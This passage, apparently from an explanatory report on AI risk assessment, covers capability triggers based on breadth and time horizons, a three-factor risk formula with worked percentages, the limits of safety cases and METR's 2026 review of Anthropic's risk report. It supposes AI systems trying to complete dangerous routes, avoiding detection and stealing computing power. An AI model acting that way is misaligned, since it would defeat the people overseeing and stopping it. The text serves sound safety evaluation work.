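A joint score needs the least precision when it only triggers closer testing. A false alarm wastes some staff time and computing power. A missed warning is more serious, so a developer should set the thresholds low and use more than one. In the example, a trigger at a geometric mean of one hour would catch only the generalist, while a trigger at eight hours in any single field would catch only the specialist. Testing any system that sets off either one would catch both.

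A system can cross a trigger without being dangerous, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In a risk estimate, joint measures of breadth and horizon can help with only one part of the calculation:

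risk = chance that the system tries × chance that it can complete a route × chance that people fail to stop it

Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a system tries to complete a route at 2 percent and the chance that people fail to stop it at 50 percent. If the steps of the route are independent, the generalist can complete it 11 percent of the time, and the risk is 0.11 percent. If the steps succeed or fail together, the risk is 0.65 percent. The assessor should report this range, since the independence assumption alone changes the estimate by a factor of six. The three chances may also depend on each other, because a system better at completing a route may be better at avoiding detection.

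Calling a system safe requires much more, because an assessor would have to show that the system lacks something essential for each plausible route. A low average doesn't show this for any of them. A short horizon in a particular skill is better evidence. If a route depends on negotiating with suppliers of computing power, the specialist's 15-minute horizon in negotiation is some reassurance. But the specialist also has a 40-hour horizon in software and might steal the computing power instead.

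METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument drew on a survey about use of the model, which METR considered little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. A breadth score based on five tasks per occupation would be open to a similar objection about sample size.

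Even a well-supported safety case will go out of date. A developer may give the same model better tools, and its next model will probably have longer horizons. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as they recently have in software, a 15-minute horizon would grow to eight hours in a year and a half. Horizons in other fields may grow more slowly, but a developer whose safety case relies on a short horizon should say in advance when it will measure that horizon again.
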